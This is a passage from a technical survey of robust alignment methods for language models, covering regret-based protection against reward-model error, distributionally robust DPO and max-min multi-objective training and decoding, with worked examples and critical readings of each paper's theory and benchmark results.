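With one good response and ten bad ones, the second condition keeps the policy from hedging. Wang, Liu and Blanchet overlook this condition when they describe large budgets. They state that every response gets some probability once $\delta$ exceeds the sum of $\hat r_i-\hat r_n$, where $\hat r_n$ is the lowest reward. That sum is 1 here, yet at a budget of 2 their own theorem correctly puts all the probability on the good response. For every response to get some probability, the budget must also exceed the sum of the gaps to the best response. They are right that the solution approaches the uniform policy for very large budgets.

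These results assume that the policy class allows any probability distribution over responses to each prompt, chosen independently of the other prompts. The problem then splits into a separate problem for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing its answers to one prompt also changes its answers to others. Wang, Liu and Blanchet treat the closed form as each prompt's target, which the network can only approximate.

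### A bonus on sampled responses

The algorithm can't list every response to a prompt, so it works with a sampled group, as GRPO does. The gradient of the regret objective is the ordinary policy gradient with $\delta$ added to the reward of the response that the adversary attacks. Suppose the current policy in the example is (0.9, 0.1, 0). The levels are 0.55, 0.75 and 0, so the second response gets the bonus. Its reward becomes 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the first, and training shifts probability towards it. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first response gets the bonus and training shifts probability back towards the first. The two effects balance at (0.7, 0.3, 0).

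A small sample may not include the response with the highest level. Wang, Liu and Blanchet therefore replace the maximum with a soft version that divides the bonus among the responses in proportion to $\exp((\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. For the policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) at $\tau=0.1$, the first two responses get bonuses of 0.06 and 0.44, and the third gets almost nothing. A lower temperature brings the soft version closer to the true maximum but makes the estimate from a sample noisier. They bound the approximation error by $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. For responses of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 and their setting of $\tau=2$, the bound is about 3,050. This is far larger than any reward, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about the trained model.

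For a group of $G$ responses, let $\tilde\pi_k$ be the probability of response $k$ divided by the sum for the group. The reward that goes into GRPO is

$$\tilde r_k=\hat r_k+\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\tilde\pi_k^{-1}\exp\big((\hat r_k-\tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\tilde\pi_\ell^{-1}\exp\big((\hat r_\ell-\tilde\delta\tilde\pi_\ell)/\tau\big)} .$$

The factor $\tilde\pi_k^{-1}$ corrects for probable responses being sampled more often, and $\tilde\delta=\delta G/n$ is the rescaled budget. GRPO already computes the required probabilities, so the extra computation is negligible.

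The rescaling relies on the sampled responses being about equally probable. If 16 responses are equally probable and equally good, a budget of $\tilde\delta=40$ gives each a bonus of 2.5. If one of them is a million times less probable than the rest, it gets almost all the weight $w_k$, but multiplying that weight by its tiny $\tilde\pi_k$ leaves almost nothing. Every bonus in the group then falls below 0.0001, and the method reduces to GRPO. Over 128 tokens, an average difference in probability of about 11% per token produces a factor of a million. The formula may therefore have much less effect in practice than in theory.

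### Choosing the budget

The simplest choice is a fixed budget. Wang, Liu and Blanchet use $\tilde\delta=2.5G$, or 40 for groups of 16, which corresponds to $\delta=2.5n$ in the original problem. If every possible response had a reward within 2.5 of the mean, the exact solution at this budget would give no response a probability above $2/n$, which is close to choosing a string of text at random. The trained policies do not behave this way, so the closed form is a poor description of what the algorithm learns.

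Their preferred budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

$$\tilde\delta=\tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To justify this, they use an inequality that bounds the reward model's expected error on the policy's responses by a multiple of the KL divergence plus a constant, so the error can be larger when the policy is further from the reference policy. The constant reflects the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses and doesn't change during training. It is unknown because it depends on the true reward, and they suggest estimating $\tilde\delta_0$ from a pilot comparison of the proxy reward with the gold reward. The reported runs drop $\tilde\delta_0$ and use ten times the KL estimate, averaged over 20 updates. The objective has no KL penalty, and the KL divergence only sets the size of the bonus.

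### The benchmark

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained for 300 updates on prompts from a public dataset of conversations. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, which Wang, Liu and Blanchet fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold reward model. The proxy and gold models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The results below are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five seeds. The proxy reward and KL divergence were measured when the gold reward peaked.

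| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret method beat GRPO by 0.16. Wang, Liu and Blanchet show the spread across seeds only as shaded one-standard-deviation bands in their plots, so readers can't test this difference from the printed figures. The version that gives the whole bonus to one response did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so regret alone doesn't explain the gain. With a fixed budget of 40, that bonus would be much larger than reward differences of only a few points. After GRPO's normalisation, the chosen response would have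 an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen about −0.26 each, almost regardless of their quality.

Tuning also favours DRRO, the winning method. They tried about 40 combinations of budget, temperature and bonus type for DRRO, and describe no comparable search for the baselines. They say they tuned with the gold reward model, although it never entered the policy updates. Every benchmarked method meant to reduce overoptimisation, except the best version of DRRO, peaked below plain GRPO, including the ensembles, which had outperformed single reward models in earlier work. The ensemble members here were small encoders such as DistilBERT, so weaker reward models may explain the difference from earlier work.

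Noise in training is a more likely cause of the low score for worst-case value than over-pessimism. An overly cautious policy should fail to raise the proxy reward, but this one raised it by 2.55 at a KL divergence of 33.3, almost the same as DRRO, and still ended up with much lower gold reward. The noise would come from the correction, which penalises the most probable response whether it is good or bad, when the budget is large.

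They repeated the comparison with two other proxies. Overoptimisation was more severe with an untuned proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. The methods performed similarly with a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, as one would expect, because an accurate reward model leaves little error to guard against.

### Moving the ambiguity set to the data

DRRO takes the reward model as given and protects the policy against its errors. A different approach is to put the ambiguity set around the preference data, in case the people or prompts at deployment differ from those in training. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on

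$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_N)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $z$ is one comparison (a prompt, two responses and a label), $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is its DPO loss and $P_N$ is the distribution of the $N$ observed comparisons. Unlike group DRO, this needs no group labels.

The distance $D$ determines what the adversary can do. With the KL divergence, it can only reweight comparisons that are already in the data. The worst-case weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger set. With the Wasserstein distance, it can also alter the comparisons. Xu and colleagues approximate that version by adding a penalty to the average loss,

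$$\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2},$$

which is large when small changes to a comparison would change its loss a lot. The theorem behind this approximation covers a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. It therefore fits small sampling errors better than a lasting difference between two populations, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the total variation distance, which lets the adversary move a fraction $\rho$ of the probability. In each batch, the adversary moves that fraction from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. Suppose four comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, averaging 0.6. With $\rho=0.25$, the weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the weighted loss is 0.85. The KL rule with $\tau=0.5$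 gives weights of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.61, and a weighted loss of 0.91.

Mandal and colleagues apply this to DPO and to both stages of RLHF. They fit the reward model to the worst-case comparisons, then train the policy on the worst-case prompts:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{D:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

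where $D_0$ is the training distribution of prompts. If the policy could answer each prompt independently, as the theory of DRRO assumes, this second stage would change nothing, for the same reason that Ramesh and colleagues' robust policy step makes no difference when the prompt names the group.

Both sets of convergence results assume a much simpler model than a language model, with fixed features and trainable linear coefficients. The bound on the error in the coefficients shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ for DPO, but only as $N^{-1/4}$ for both of Xu and colleagues' robust versions. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust versions and four times as many for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether robustness needs that much more data or whether a better proof would give the same rate as DPO.

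### Results on shifted and unshifted data

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested it on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. They used 5,000 examples for PPO and 400,000 for DPO. The scores were:

| $\rho$ | PPO, same data | PPO, HHH | PPO, MT Bench | DPO, same data | DPO, HHH | DPO, MT Bench |
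|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.4 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Robust training did not visibly lower scores on unshifted data. The DPO score on that data rose by 3.6 points, more than the best gain on either shifted dataset. Protection against shift can't explain that gain, but giving more weight to comparisons that the policy gets wrong may have made training more effective. The PPO gains at $\rho=0.1$ are small, and they mostly disappear at higher values of $\rho$.

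The drawback is easier to see in the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning. The average rose from 72.3 with standard training to 72.9 at $\rho=0.2$, about one standard error. Reasoning improved from 66.8 to 71.4, with a standard error of about 2.4 on the difference, while the harder chat comparisons fell from 45.0 to 42.5, with a standard error of about 0.7. At larger values of $\rho$ the average fell to 61.0 at $\rho=0.4$ and 46.4 at $\rho=1$, where each update uses only the comparison with the highest loss in the batch. A developer who doesn't know how large the shift will be has little room for error in choosing $\rho$.

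Xu and colleagues tested a known shift in preferences. They trained GPT-2 on comparisons generated from a mixture of two rewards, one for fearful text and one for angry text, with most of the weight on fear. They then evaluated the policy as the weight moved towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but deteriorated as the preferences shifted, while the Wasserstein and KL versions stayed stable and overtook it. The paper plots these results without printing the values, so it is hard to quantify how much worse the Wasserstein and KL versions did at the training mixture.

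In a second test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five, including the two used in training. Mandal and colleagues' DPO results also showed gains where nothing had changed.

Their largest gains came on general benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version with $\tau=0.01$ was more accurate than DPO on instruction following (0.75 vs. 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 vs. 0.03), but less accurate on multistep reasoning (0.36 vs. 0.44). These benchmarks don't measure a shift in preferences. The comparison also leaves out the model before preference training, so it's unclear whether the robust version improved the model or only damaged it less than DPO did.

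### Wrong labels and the choice of shift

A reweighting adversary gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, and mislabelled comparisons tend to have one. Suppose the policy's margin is $\beta h=2$ in favour of the better response in every pair, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A wrong label then has a loss 2 higher than a correct one. With the KL rule at $\tau=1$, each wrong label gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct one, and wrong labels together get 45% of the total weight. An objective that protects against a change in preferences can therefore make the policy more vulnerable to errors in the data.

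*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this by applying the ambiguity only to the preference label. It argues that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, whereas human preferences are noisy and more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A and that the adversary may change this share by up to 10 percentage points. The adversary chooses 80%, so with $\beta=1$ the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.39. The policy becomes less confident about each comparison instead of concentrating on the ones it gets wrong.

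Training against the worst reward function near the learned one does little to protect against other shifts, such as a change in the prompts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that the shifts a policy can withstand depend on the shape of the ambiguity set as well as its radius. It also warns that the distance used to define a Wasserstein set may not match what people consider similar. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares these methods with robust control, where the adversary changes how the environment responds to actions instead of which response people prefer. *TPO* (2026) tries to cover several shifts at once, with separate levels of uncertainty for the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences for each prompt.

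## Solving for the worst-case weights in training and at decoding

When the adversary can only choose among a few known reward components, its strategy is a list of $K$ weights. MaxMin-RLHF finds the worst-off group under the current policy, then makes a PPO update on that group's reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy for any fixed weights has an exact formula, so a developer can estimate that policy's score without training it, and can instead solve for the weights before training the policy.

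### The dual function

Write $\langle\lambda,r\rangle$ for the weighted reward $\sum_k\lambda_kr_k$. With one set of weights for all prompts, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\langle\lambda,r(x,y)\rangle-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The two players can swap order, so fix the weights and look for the best policy. For a single prompt, the bracket equals

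$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda),\qquad \pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\langle\lambda,r(x,y)\rangle/\beta)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp(\langle\lambda,r(x,y)\rangle/\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy tilted towards responses with a high weighted reward. The adversary then has to minimise

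$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\big(\langle\lambda,r(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big).$$

The function $D$ is convex, and its slope with respect to $\lambda_k$ is the expected reward of $\pi_\lambda$ on component $k$. If two components with positive weight have different expected rewards, moving a little weight from the higher to the lower reduces $D$. At the minimum, all components with positive weight therefore have the same expected reward, and those with zero weight score at least as high, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Unlike in the dual without a KL penalty, the minimizing weights also determine the policy, because each weight vector has only one best policy.

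This example has one prompt, $\beta=1$, and a reference policy that picks responses A and B equally often. A has rewards (1, 0) and B has rewards (0, 1). The last column gives the max-min objective, which is the lowest expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Weights | Probability of A | Expected rewards | $D(\lambda)$ | Max-min objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.620 | 0.158 |
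| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.622 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0.531 | 0.347 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Every value of $D$ is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. The bound equals the objective when the weights are equal, so those weights are optimal and both components score 0.5.

### Does one reward take all the weight?

This example contradicts a claim in an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The appendix states that the solution to MaxMin-RLHF always puts all the weight on a single reward, and it proposes a shortcut on that basis: compute $D$ once for each reward and train on the one with the lowest value. Here both rewards give 0.620, so the shortcut could pick either one. The resulting policy would leave the other component at 0.269, when 0.5 is possible.

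The statement is true only for a fixed policy, because the adversary can then always reach the worst case by choosing one component. In $D$ the policy responds to the weights, which makes $D$ curved and convex, so its minimum can be anywhere on the simplex. Huang and colleagues prove this convexity for the version of $D$ used in their main method. They leave the max-min application to future work, so the error doesn't affect their experiments.

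Some problems have a single-reward solution. If B's rewards are (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), the optimal weights at $\beta=1$ are (0, 1), and the components score 0.378 and 0.311. The KL penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference that the second component remains lower even when the policy is trained on it alone. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.72, the policy can move far enough to equalise the two. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal weights are (0.29, 0.71), and both components score 0.333. A developer can test for the single-reward case by training on one reward alone and checking whether every other component scores at least as high.

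The shortcut fails with the normalisation that Wang and colleagues use for max-min training, which makes $D$ exactly zero for each reward on its own. The rule then gives no way to choose between the rewards. Any mixture of two rewards that lead to different policies has a negative $D$, so the optimum then always involves at least two rewards.

### Estimating the weights from samples

Huang and colleagues designed their main method for safety constraints. It maximises a helpfulness reward on condition that each safety score exceeds the reference policy's by a set margin. The weights on the safety scores need not sum to one, but the dual function has the same form. They sample responses from the reference policy, score each once, and minimise the estimated $D$ by gradient descent. They then do a single ordinary training run on the weighted reward. In one illustration they used 1,000 prompts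 with 128 responses each. They can reuse the same scores for other values of $\beta$ or other margins, so finding the weights takes little compute compared with training.

Restricting the weights to the simplex would adapt this to the max-min problem. It would work best when $\beta$ is large, because the samples come from the reference policy, and at small $\beta$ the best policy favours much better responses than those samples contain. If the weighted reward were Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ would have a mean reward 10 standard deviations higher, while the best of 128 samples would typically be only about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated weights would then balance the components for the best sampled responses, but the trained policy could produce responses with much higher rewards.

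### Combining single-objective policies

MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids this last training run as well. It assumes that the developer already has one policy $\pi_k$ for each reward, trained with the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy. Substituting the normalised rewards, $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, into the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ cancels the reference policy, because the weights sum to one, and leaves

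$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^K\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

In the first example, the single-objective policies choose A with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Their product with equal weights is the same for A and B, which gives the even split found above. MPO therefore only has to learn the weights. At each step, it draws a prompt, samples responses from the reference policy, estimates the gradient of $D$ and makes a multiplicative-weights update. It returns the average of the weights over all steps.

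The printed algorithm mistakenly uses $\pi_k$ alone in its estimate. Because the samples come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it should use the ratios $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the paper's formula for the objective does. The error counts the reference probability twice, once in the sampling and once in the sum. For two responses of 50 tokens, a 10% difference in average probability per token would give one response about 117 times too much influence.

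In a test on film reviews with LLaMA 3.2-3B, the learned weights were 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. The resulting policy scored higher on the max-min objective than the policies for six evenly spaced weightings, including both single-reward policies, so the solution mixes the rewards in this practical case too.

The larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B and aimed for responses that were helpful, harmless and humorous. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the single-objective models. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

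| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 |

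With the weaker KL penalty, MPO scored 1.5 points higher than Reward Soups on the minimum but 2.4 points lower on the average. With the stronger penalty, MPO scored higher on both. At $\beta=0.1$, all three methods made the model less helpful than before training. The humour policy got almost no weight at that setting because the harmless policy was already humorous enough. MPO needs all the single-objective policies in memory, and adding an objective requires solving for the weights again.

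### Fast RL: updating the weights during training

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the weights moving while the policy trains. Their method, Fast RL, maximises the lowest expected reward. For each batch, it scores the responses on every component, updates the weights, and runs PPO on the weighted reward with a KL penalty. The weights then carry over to the next batch. The basic rule is the multiplicative-weights update, and a second version for conflicting rewards adds two adjustments:

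$$\lambda_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\lambda_k\exp\big(-\eta\,\mathrm{smooth}(r_k)+b_k\big)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\exp\big(-\eta\,\mathrm{smooth}(r_j)+b_j\big)}.$$

The smoothing function limits the effect of extreme rewards. Li and colleagues describe $b_k$ as prior knowledge about which rewards matter more. Without smoothing, adding $b_k$ is equivalent to subtracting $b_k/\eta$ from the reward when updating the weights. By choosing $b_k$, the developer therefore decides how low one reward must be to count as worse than another.

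They interpret the max-min objective as the mean of the rewards minus a constant $C$ times their standard deviation. This is exact for two rewards, with $C=1$, because the lower reward is below the mean by half the gap between the two, which is also their standard deviation. With more rewards, $C$ depends on their values. It is 1.41 for rewards of (0, 1, 1) and 0.71 for (0, 0, 1), so the max-min objective is not equivalent to a fixed penalty on inequality.

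More seriously, the paper gives two opposite versions of the update. The equation multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta r_k)$, which favours low rewards, but the pseudo-code in the appendix multiplies it by $\exp(+\eta r_k)$, which favours high ones. If the experiments used the pseudo-code as printed, they trained the policy on its best reward.

### What Fast RL achieved

The first test trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The rewards were METEOR and BLEU, which measure overlap with a reference reply; BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning; and an intent score, which checks whether the reply has the right purpose. The baselines were PPO with fixed weights and constrained reinforcement learning, which tries to hold every reward at a threshold. With two, three and four rewards, Fast RL had the highest evaluation score, an average of six separate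 measures of wording and diversity. Constrained training became unstable when BLEU was added to METEOR and intent. Only Fast RL stayed stable with all four rewards, but its score fell after about 75 epochs, which Li and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation.

GPT-4 also compared the three methods on 50 conversations. It chose Fast RL's reply 66% of the time, the constrained method's 22% and PPO's 10%. The margin is large even for a small sample, but GPT-4 was prompted to pick the "most moderate" reply, which may not be the best one.

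The scales of these rewards make it doubtful that the gain came from balancing them. In the runs with three rewards, BLEU stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.004, while the intent score was between 0.42 and 0.50. No plausible improvement would raise BLEU above the intent score. With a step size of 0.1, BLEU's weight relative to intent would grow 37-fold over 80 updates and keep growing. If the weight update had the opposite sign, intent's weight would come to dominate instead. Smoothing or a bias term could prevent either outcome, but the paper doesn't give the settings for them or the step size.

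The other two tests compared Fast RL to fixed weights on question answering (T5-large) and on helpfulness and safety (LLaMA-7B). The cost score in the second test is a learned measure of harm, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Fixed weights | Fast RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Relevance | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Question answering | Factuality | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| Question answering | Completeness | 0.226 | 0.243 |
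| Helpfulness and safety | Helpfulness reward | 1.818 | 1.906 |
| Helpfulness and safety | Safety cost | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| Helpfulness and safety | Safe responses | 44.26% | 44.89% |

The question-answering result is what a max-min objective should produce. The lowest reward, completeness, rose by 0.017 and the other two barely changed, so the average rose slightly. However, only the completeness score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, so its zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1 to every completeness score would make relevance the lowest reward. When GPT-4 compared 50 answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, Fast RL won 30% of the comparisons and lost 8%, while fixed weights won 22% and lost 22%.

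The safety result fits the max-min objective less well. With the sign of the cost reversed, safety was always the lower component, at about −0.9 compared with 1.9 for helpfulness. A worst-case adversary would therefore put nearly all the weight on safety, but helpfulness gained 0.088 and safety only 0.022, and more than half of the responses still counted as unsafe. This pattern seems more consistent with the sign in the pseudo-code than with the one in the equation, although two related rewards can rise together under many weightings.

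Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a reliable reward model from an unreliable one. If a faulty reward model always gives low scores, the adversary will direct training towards raising its scores.

### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding: new weights for every block

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), by Son and colleagues, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and solves for the weights while the model writes. The obstacle is that a reward model scores complete responses, whereas the method has to choose between unfinished ones. It therefore needs a value function for each reward, which predicts the final score of a partial response $y_{\le t}$ if the reference model writes the rest:

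$$V_k(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb E\big[r_k(x,y)\mid y_{\le t},\;\text{rest of }y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Son and colleagues train one small network, based on GPT-2, with a separate output for each reward. They sample complete responses from the reference model, score them, and train the network to predict each final score from every partial version of the response by minimising the squared error. An epoch takes about eight hours on one GPU.

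At each step, the players face the same game as before, with values in place of rewards and the next block of text $z$ in place of the whole response. The worst-case weights minimise

$$\beta\log\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k\lambda_kV_k(x,[y_{\le t},z])\Big).$$

The algorithm does the following:

1. Sample 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each from the reference model.
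2. Estimate each candidate's value on every reward.
3. Start from equal weights and make a fixed number of multiplicative updates towards the minimum.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted value, and return to step 1 until the response ends.

Suppose two equally probable candidates have helpfulness and harmlessness values of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Equal weights favour the first. At $\beta=2$, which Son and colleagues used in their main tests, the exact worst-case weights are (0, 1), so RMOD should choose the second. If a later block raises harmlessness above helpfulness, the weight moves to helpfulness. In one published example with five rewards, truthfulness had a large weight for the first two blocks, and safety gained weight in the last two.

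RMOD's adversary can change the weights for every prompt and block, but only before the response is finished, so RMOD's objective falls between the minimum of the expected rewards and the expected value of the minimum reward. RMOD also plans only one block ahead, because its values are computed as if the reference model will generate everything after that block.

### Where the algorithm departs from the game

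RMOD always picks the best candidate, while the game's solution is a probability distribution. In practice, $\beta$ therefore affects only the weights, and the strength of optimisation depends on the number and length of the blocks. For each block, choosing the best of 16 candidates adds at most about 1.84 to the KL divergence, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Son and colleagues state that a large $\beta$ gives nearly equal weights and a small $\beta$ concentrates them on a single reward. (They write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$.) The exact solution can do the opposite, as in the second two-response example, where $\beta=1$ put all the weight on one reward and $\beta=0.1$ divided it between two. Their experiments show the pattern they describe, but a simpler explanation is that the algorithm starts each block from equal weights and makes updates that grow with $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ leaves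 the weights close to equal.

The printed update also counts the reference probability twice, as MPO's does. If two candidates are 16 tokens long and one has 1.5 times the other's average probability per token, it counts about 660 times as much. The weights may then depend mostly on a single candidate and favour whichever reward that candidate scores lowest on.

### Results with two to ten objectives

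The main test used the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o rated each response for both qualities, and a response won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the two for the reference model's response. The worst-case reward in the table comes from the reward models that the methods optimised.

| Method | Worst-case reward | GPT-4o win rate | KL divergence | Seconds per 100 tokens |
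|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | up to 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Same decoding, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | up to 28.1 | 3.14 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 336 | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The fairest comparison is with equal weights, since the rest of the decoding is the same. RMOD's worst-case reward is clearly higher, and with 8 candidates per block it reaches 1.13, about the same as equal weights with 16. The advantage mostly disappears with an outside judge. RMOD's win rate is 1.5 points higher, which is within the noise because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,024 prompts.

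A test on complete responses raises further doubt about using the minimum. Son and colleagues sampled 16 responses and picked the best using the reward models themselves, without value functions. Picking the response with the highest minimum reward gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 57.0% for the highest average and 58.5% for helpfulness alone. They attribute the minimum's poor result to overoptimisation of the harmlessness model.

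The trained baselines are weak too. The GRPO model's KL divergence of 336 suggests that it had drifted very far from the reference, while the DPO model had hardly moved. Son and colleagues also describe a max-min version of GRPO, which trains the policy on each prompt using the reward with the lowest average over the sampled responses. That would be a closer comparison, but they report no result for it in their tables.

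The test with up to ten objectives used ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations with the values, rights and duties relevant to them. The model wrote a one-sentence comment on each situation, and a separate model estimated how strongly the comment supported values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of objectives tested, though the worst-case reward of both methods declined as the number grew. Part of this decline is automatic, since adding a reward can never raise the minimum for a given response. When the values were added in reverse order, the worst-case reward with two objectives was already lower than in the original order, so a few difficult values probably account for much of the decline.

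### The effect on average reward, and the cost

The published tables don't include average rewards for RMOD, so readers can judge the trade-off only from plots and examples. On UltraFeedback, with five rewards, equal-weight decoding lowered safety while improving the other rewards. RMOD improved safety, and Son and colleagues describe the trade-off on the other rewards as minimal. In one sample answer, which they chose to illustrate the method, RMOD scored 0.47 lower on harmlessness than equal-weight decoding and 1.49 higher on helpfulness, so the average rose.

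When Son and colleagues removed safety, the other four rewards no longer conflicted, and RMOD scored higher than equal weights on all of them. The max-min objective can't explain this, because equal-weight decoding picks the candidate with the highest estimated average at every block. It should therefore have the higher average if those estimates are right and choosing one block at a time is good enough. RMOD's lead suggests that one of these assumptions fails. Errors in the value estimates probably contribute, because on UltraFeedback the improvement was largest with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens, and Son and colleagues suspect that the network struggles to distinguish very short blocks.

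Decoding takes about 4.5% longer when solving for the weights than when using equal weights. Both methods spend most of their time sampling and scoring 16 candidates for every block, which makes them about ten times slower than ordinary generation.

The distilled version avoids this extra computation. Son and colleagues ran RMOD on 16,000 training prompts and fine-tuned the original model on the responses for three epochs. The distilled model generates one response at normal speed and keeps about 79% of RMOD's worst-case reward. Changing the objectives would require generating new responses and training again, which gives up the main advantage of working at decoding time. Son and colleagues didn't distil the equal-weight responses, so it is unclear how much of the distilled model's performance comes from the worst-case weights and how much from training on the best of many candidates.

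## A soft minimum over rubric criteria

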